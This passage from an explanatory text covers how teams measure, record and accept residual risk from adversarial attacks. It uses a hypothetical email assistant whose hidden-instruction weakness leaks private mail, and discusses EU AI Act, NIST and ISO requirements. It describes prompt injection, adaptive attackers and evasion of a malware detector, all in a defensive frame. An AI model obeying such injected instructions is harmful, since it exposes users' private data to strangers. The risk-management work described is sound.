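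Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies shouldn't build a robust model at all. Their case starts with a comparison of errors. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust one makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

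(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Bunzel's average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.59 points, so attacks would have to make up about 8% of all inputs to justify it.

The answer changes if successful attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the acceptable loss when 1% of inputs are attacks rises from 0.95 points to 8.7, and the robust model becomes the better choice. But if a quarter of attacks still succeed against that model, as they do against the best one on the leaderboard, the two models are almost exactly equal. The calculation also leaves out the extra cost of training.

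### A fraud that a robust model wouldn't have stopped

One of the eight cases concerns a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people and made deepfakes, artificial videos that imitated a live person's responses. The system accepted the videos, and the criminals used the stolen identities to collect $77 million through false invoices.

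A classifier that resists small pixel changes would probably not have helped, since a good deepfake looks like the person. Raff and colleagues recommend changing the process instead. The office could register each person face to face and issue a cryptographic key for signing invoices, so that a criminal with only a photograph could not sign. They also suggest fingerprints, or several checks together.

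Nobody tested these remedies at the tax office. Registering in person is slow, and criminals can steal keys or trick people into using them. The case shows that face recognition was a poor choice as the main check, but not how much fraud the alternative would have prevented.

In another of the eight cases, however, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because the antivirus company Cylance couldn't keep its machine-learning detector away from attackers. The detector ran on customers' own computers, so people could take it apart, find text that it associated with harmless programs and add that text to malware, which the detector then passed as safe. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust machine learning for some governments, banks and suppliers of models, and expect other companies to need it eventually.

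Their estimates of how likely each type of attack is rest largely on judgement, and their cases don't include a language-model agent that reads mail from strangers. The principle still applies to System B, because a confirmation step can stop a harmful message whatever wording led the assistant to write it.

System A is closer to the antivirus product, because anyone who buys a car with the classifier in it can study it at home. Its developers could have the car compare each sign with a map, so that a sticker on a familiar stop sign would no longer be enough to fool it. But the map won't include a temporary stop sign that workers put up that morning, so the car would still depend on the classifier to recognize it.

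## Recording and accepting residual risk

A release run on System B produces a figure such as an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5%, and somebody has to decide whether users should get that version. That decision also depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. If a bakery and a law firm both use the assistant, a hidden instruction may work equally often on both copies, but it could do more harm at the law firm, where the assistant reads clients' files instead of questions about opening hours.

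### Why an attack success rate is not yet a risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its guidance on managing AI risk, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The ASR covers only part of the likelihood, the chance that an attack works once somebody tries it. The team also needs to know how often people attack (*exposure*), what a successful attack costs (*consequence*) and how soon anyone would notice (*detection*):

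expected harm per year = attempts per year × ASR × share that later safeguards miss × average harm per success

How quickly the team detects a failure affects the last term. If the assistant leaks a password and the team changes it within a minute, the leak probably does no harm, but if nobody notices for a month, the attacker has that long to use it.

Suppose the bakery faces 20 attack attempts a year and loses $200 for each one that succeeds, while the law firm faces 2,000 and loses $50,000 for each. With an ASR of 0.5% and no later safeguards, the expected loss is $20 a year for the bakery and $500,000 a year for the law firm.

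Expected harm doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Losing $10,000 every year and losing $500,000 once in 50 years have the same annual average, but a small company might not survive the $500,000 loss.

Red-teamers can make an attack work without knowing its impact, so someone has to estimate that separately. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists exploitation and impact assessment as separate phases.

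### A record for System B

In the release run, the team sends System B 1,200 different hostile e-mails, once each. The filter is on, but the confirmation step is off because a script can't stand in for a user who reads the question. Six of the e-mails get the assistant to send private mail to a stranger. The team then estimates how many leaks to expect:

1. Six successes in 1,200 attempts is 0.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.2% to 1.1%.
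2. The team assumes that strangers make 50 injection attempts a month against all its users together, or 600 a year. About 3 would succeed, or 6.5 at the upper end of the interval.
3. It also assumes that users stop 90% of the bad messages when the assistant asks for confirmation. That leaves between 0.3 and 0.65 leaks a year.

If leaks happen independently, 0.3 leaks a year means a 26% chance of at least one within the year, and 0.65 means a 48% chance. The residual-risk record contains the estimate and everything someone would need to challenge it. As before, all the entries are invented.

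| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A hidden instruction in an e-mail makes the assistant send private mail to a stranger |
| Threat model | A stranger who knows users' addresses and which assistant they have, and sends each user one message |
| System version | Release candidate of 5 October 2026, identified by the hash of its manifest |
| Measured rate | 6 successes in 1,200 attempts, or 0.5% (0.2% to 1.1%), with the filter on and confirmation off |
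| Untested attacks | Calendar invitations; text inside pictures; attackers who know the filter's rules |
| Safeguards | Input filter; confirmation before the first message to any new address, assumed to stop 90% |
| Estimated harm | 0.3 to 0.65 leaks a year at about $20,000 each, or $6,000 to $13,000 a year |
| Decision | Accept under a time-limited exception, because the interval extends above the 1% limit |
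| Owner | Ines Moreau, head of product |
| Expiry date | 4 December 2026 |
| Events that reopen it | A new model, tool or searchable source; two confirmed leaks within three months; a newly published attack that works on this version |

The owner is a person rather than a department so that there is someone to call at night. If the owner changes jobs, their successor has to sign the record or change the decision. The record belongs under version control beside the manifest. It should link to the six successful e-mails rather than include their text, because some of its readers shouldn't have working attacks.

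### Testing the assumptions

The release run measured only the ASR. The other inputs are guesses, and the table shows how the estimate changes if one input changes at a time.

| What changes | Leaks per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| The true ASR is at the upper end of its interval | 0.65 |
| Two of the six successes leaked data through a web request, which needs no confirmation | 1.2 |
| Users stop only half the bad messages | 1.5 |
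| One attempt in ten comes from an attacker who adapts and succeeds 30% of the time | 2.1 |
| Strangers make 500 attempts a month | 3 |

The interval covers only random variation in the 1,200 attempts, which affects the estimate least. If the last three changes all applied at once, the estimate would be about 100 leaks a year.

The team has no field data to support its estimate of 50 attempts a month. It can count only the hostile messages that its filter catches, so the count is a minimum. Exposure also grows with the number of users, and it could jump if somebody publishes a working attack.

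The 90% figure is easier to check. The team could send harmless imitation attacks to 50 volunteers and count how many stop the resulting message. If 45 did, the 95% interval for the true share would be 79% to 96%, which would put the estimate at about 0.1 to 0.6 leaks a year. But volunteers who know about the trial will probably be more careful than a user who has already answered dozens of questions that day. An attacker can also choose an address that looks like the dentist's, which may fool the user as well as the assistant.

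The most doubtful assumption is that real attackers resemble the tested ones and don't adapt. An attacker who has practised on the same assistant will send only the e-mails that work. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. NIST also warns that risk measured in a laboratory may differ from risk in real use.

Adaptation also changes the timing of leaks. An attacker who finds an e-mail that works will send it to every user at once, so several years with few or no leaks might be followed by thirty in one morning. To prepare, the team can watch for many assistants writing to the same new address within an hour and block that address for everyone.

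Once the version is live, incidents are another check on the estimate. If the true rate were 0.3 leaks a year, the chance of two or more in three months would be about 0.3%, and at 0.65 a year it would be about 1.2%. Two confirmed leaks in three months are therefore good evidence that an assumption was wrong, which is why the team reopens the record if that happens. Three months without a leak prove much less, because they're consistent with a true rate of up to 12 a year, even if the team would have noticed every leak.

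### Four possible decisions

NIST's *Manage* playbook lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it. A team considering a release candidate has slightly different choices. The table shows one workable way to assign who may make each choice.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Who may take it | Example for System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce | A fix costs less than the harm it would prevent | The developers | Block attachments to new addresses |
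| Restrict use | A few users, tools or sources carry most of the risk | The product's manager | Turn off sending for payroll staff |
| Accept | The remaining risk is within a limit that management set in advance | A manager who answers for the harm | Release the version and sign the record |
| Withhold release | The risk is over the limit, or a severe outcome has an unknown frequency | The head of security; any tester for one day | Keep the previous version |

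It should take less authority to stop a release than to accept a risk. A manager who wrongly accepts a risk may expose users' private mail, which is worse than a tester delaying a good version by a day. The developer who made the change shouldn't accept its risk, because she has a deadline to meet.

Withholding a release also carries risk, because users keep the current version. If attacks against it succeed 2% of the time, 600 attempts a year would produce 12 successes instead of 3. The team should therefore compare the candidate with both the limit and the live version. If neither version is acceptable, the team can switch off the assistant's ability to send mail until one is. NIST recommends safely stopping development and deployment when severe harm is happening or imminent, until the organisation can manage the risk.

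The table omits risk transfer, such as buying insurance, because it doesn't change what happens to the user. Even if an insurer pays the company after a leak, the stranger still has the user's mail.

Ines Moreau signs the record accepting the risk, but the people whose mail might leak are her customers' staff, and nobody asked them. The playbook recommends procedures for telling organisations that buy or use a system about its residual risks, known limits and conditions for safe use. For System B, that might mean telling customers, before they sign a contract, that hidden instructions sometimes work, that users must read each confirmation question, and that nobody has tested calendar invitations. Customers can then decide whether payroll staff should have the assistant at all.

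### Turning a failed gate into an exception

Suppose the team requires the upper end of a release candidate's two-sided 95% interval to be below 1%. This version's interval ends at 1.1%, so the version fails. It would pass with a one-sided 95% bound, which would be just under 1%, but the team can't switch to that bound now because it would be choosing the rule after seeing the result.

Testing another 1,200 e-mails might help. If six more succeeded, the upper end would fall to 0.9%. But writing the e-mails takes weeks, and the team would have had to plan the second batch before the first run. Meanwhile, customers may need the new version because it fixes something else.

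A *time-limited exception* allows the release without pretending that the gate passed:

1. The result stays marked as a failure. Nobody raises the limit or deletes the run.
2. The record's owner writes down which gate failed, which version the exception covers, why the release can't wait, and what work would make the exception unnecessary.
3. A second person with authority to accept the risk signs it.
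4. The pipeline checks the signature, the date and the version's hash before releasing anything. If somebody changes a line of the system prompt, the hash no longer matches and the gate blocks the release again.
5. On the expiry date, the pipeline takes an action that the team chose in advance.

The last step matters because an expiry date alone has no effect on a running system. For System B, the assistant could lose its ability to write to new addresses on 4 December unless somebody has made a new decision by then. That's inconvenient enough to make a manager schedule the decision, and it's safer than leaving the assistant unchanged.

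Outcomes covered by the zero-tolerance rule, such as sending a password to a stranger, shouldn't qualify for an ordinary exception. The hardest case is an urgent fix that closes a serious vulnerability but fails a zero-tolerance test for a different reason. Switching off the affected feature is then usually better than either releasing the fix or keeping the current version.

The team should also count its open exceptions. If most releases need one, either the limit is unrealistic or the product isn't safe enough, and the team can't find out which by signing more exceptions.

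### How records go wrong

An exception of 60 days, renewed five times, lasts almost a year. By then the supplier may have replaced the model twice, and the 0.5% would describe a version no longer in use. SC World, a security trade publication, gives a similar example of a document-search system that passed its tests and then gained three document collections and two outside services within six months, with no new test of who could access what. Each renewal should require a new test run and a signature from someone more senior than the last signatory, so that people don't renew the exception out of habit.

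The $20,000 per leak in System B's record is an average that hides a severe case. Of the six successful e-mails, five leaked meeting times, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and one leaked a scan of the user's passport, at a cost of about $115,000. One passport leak in 1,200 attempts is a rate of 0.08%, with an upper end of about 0.5%. After confirmation, that means one passport leak every 20 years by the central estimate, but one every three or four years at the upper end. At that upper end, passport leaks alone would cost about $32,000 a year, more than twice the record's highest figure for all leaks. Passport scans therefore need a separate record and probably a separate safeguard.

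Risk totals often count untested attacks as zero. If nobody has tested calendar invitations, their row in the spreadsheet is left blank and adds nothing to the total. Suppose 60 of the 600 attempts a year arrive as calendar invitations, which the filter doesn't inspect, and half of those succeed. With 90% of the bad messages stopped at confirmation, that's 3 leaks a year, ten times the estimate for e-mail. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it either high or low. The row should therefore read "unknown", and the team should test invitations or stop the assistant from reading them.

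A list of successful attacks doesn't show which channels and safeguards went untested, which is one of SC World's complaints about security reports. A better report lists every channel and safeguard with its test result or a note that it wasn't tested.

The safeguards field can also be wrong. A test in which the model declines to email a stranger doesn't show whether the mail system would have allowed the email. SC World recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker and checking that the surrounding system still blocks the action. System B's team can replace the assistant with a short program that tries to email 500 new addresses, and check that a confirmation question appears for each one. This tests whether the safeguard exists, but not how users answer the question.

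Small risks also add up. If a product has twelve hazards, each expected to cause 0.3 incidents a year, the expected total is 3.6 incidents a year. Signing off on each hazard separately doesn't mean that anyone has accepted that total.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires much of this documentation for *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain products and safety components covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. An ordinary e-mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that a customer uses to sort job applications could be. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so System A's developers would meet the Act's requirements mostly through those rules.

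The European Commission publishes the wording online, and four of its pages matter most here: *Article 9*, *Article 13*, *Article 15* and *Annex IV*.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", so neither a single average over all hazards nor twelve separate records with no total would be enough. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. If System B's developers could have redesigned the assistant, warning users instead would not meet this requirement.

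Testing must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The article sets no number, so a pass mark of 1%, set before the run, would qualify, as would 10% if the provider could defend it. The article also doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Legal scholars have disagreed about what "acceptable" should mean. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written before the law was final, called the Commission's original approach unworkable and supported adding reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The Commission's draft covered "any" residual risk, while the final article covers only the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard, and only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI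 Act* connects the final wording to the safety-regulation principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a developer keeps reducing the risk until the burden of the next step would grossly outweigh its benefit. This reading is sensible, but the article doesn't use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that a provider must address where appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes that an adversary causes from natural ones. Article 15 covers faults and errors in its paragraph on robustness and attackers in its paragraph on cybersecurity, which can mislead readers. A customer who wants to know how a system handles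 attacks such as stickers on stop signs should therefore read both parts of the supplier's documents.

The vagueness arises because high-risk systems use such varied techniques for such varied purposes that useful general criteria are hard to derive, according to *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE. A limit of 1% might be too lax for a system that opens doors and far too strict for one that sorts photographs.

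Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The untested calendar invitations are arguably one such circumstance. The article doesn't require an interval, an attack budget or a particular format, so a percentage alone might satisfy it.

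Under Annex IV, the provider's technical file must include robustness metrics, test logs, a description of the risk management system, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The annex doesn't separately require a signed acceptance of the remaining risk or an expiry date for that acceptance.

Under one item in the annex, the provider can describe planned changes in advance and how it will keep the system compliant, which is especially useful to a team with a CI pipeline. System A's developers could describe their monthly retraining this way, including the tests that each new version must pass.

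Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy, these providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties may apply to the supplier of System B's model, but the supplier's tests won't cover System B's own tools and filter.

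The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Many guides still give the old dates of application.

| Provision | Applies from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9, 13 and 15, and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I | Every numerical threshold; who accepts the risk and for how long |
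| Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | The attacks, their budget and the pass mark |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption will be hard to apply to a system that changes every week, because a year of merges could produce a different product even if no single merge is significant. A cautious team would compare each version with the one on the market on the relevant date, much as it does to catch a slow decline in robustness.

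A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. Smaller companies face lower limits.

### NIST and ISO

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and under revision by NIST, calls for organisations to document the residual risks to both the buyers of a system and its end users (Manage 1.4). Its playbook suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or done little to reduce.

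Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as the sum of all *unmitigated* risks. Read literally, that could exclude System B's 0.3 leaks a year, because the confirmation step has mitigated the risk. Elsewhere, the framework uses the international definition, the risk remaining after treatment, which clearly includes those leaks. The second definition is better for a record.

NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. It advises organisations to follow their sector's rules and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also expects tolerances to change over time, which is another reason to give every acceptance an expiry date.

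ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify compliance with it. Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment and requires designated managers to approve the acceptance of any risks that remain. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on AI risk management, adapted from a general risk management standard, and organisations can't be certified against it. Neither standard sets a maximum attack success rate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for accepting risks, but that company could have properly accepted an attack success rate of 20%.

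A team that follows both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't need two sets of records, because NIST hosts a table that matches the items in one to those in the other. For example, the table matches NIST's item on third-party risks to the ISO sections on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A *safety case* can explain why test results justify releasing a system, which none of these documents does. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check.

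For System B, the main claim might be that this version's risk of sending private mail to strangers is acceptable for office staff until 4 December 2026. The argument could have four parts:

- **Strangers rarely get the assistant to try.** The evidence is the release run, with 6 successes in 1,200 attempts.
- **Users stop most of the messages it does try to send.** The evidence is the trial with 50 volunteers and the test that a confirmation question always appears.
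- **A leak does limited damage.** The evidence is that the assistant can't open mail older than 30 days, and that an alarm goes off when several assistants write to the same new address.
- **The remaining risk is within the company's limit.** The evidence is the signed record, including the exception.

Owotogbe and colleagues similarly describe a robustness claim as a statement that an identified system will behave acceptably under stated conditions and by stated criteria. They stress that evidence about one kind of change doesn't establish robustness under another. A reviewer would therefore object to the first part of this argument, because 1,200 fixed e-mails are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts.

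If all 600 attempts got past the model, a confirmation step that stops 90% would leave 60 leaks a year. The confirmation step can't support the main claim on its own, so the developers need either better evidence about adaptive attackers or an argument that doesn't depend on the model.

They could set the mail server to block anything the assistant sends to an address the user has never written to. The claim about strangers would then hold however the attacker worded the e-mail, as long as the server enforced the rule and the assistant had no other way to send data out. Tests can check both conditions directly. However, the rule would also stop the assistant from answering new customers, and the reviewer would next ask what happens when an attacker takes over the account of somebody the user already knows.
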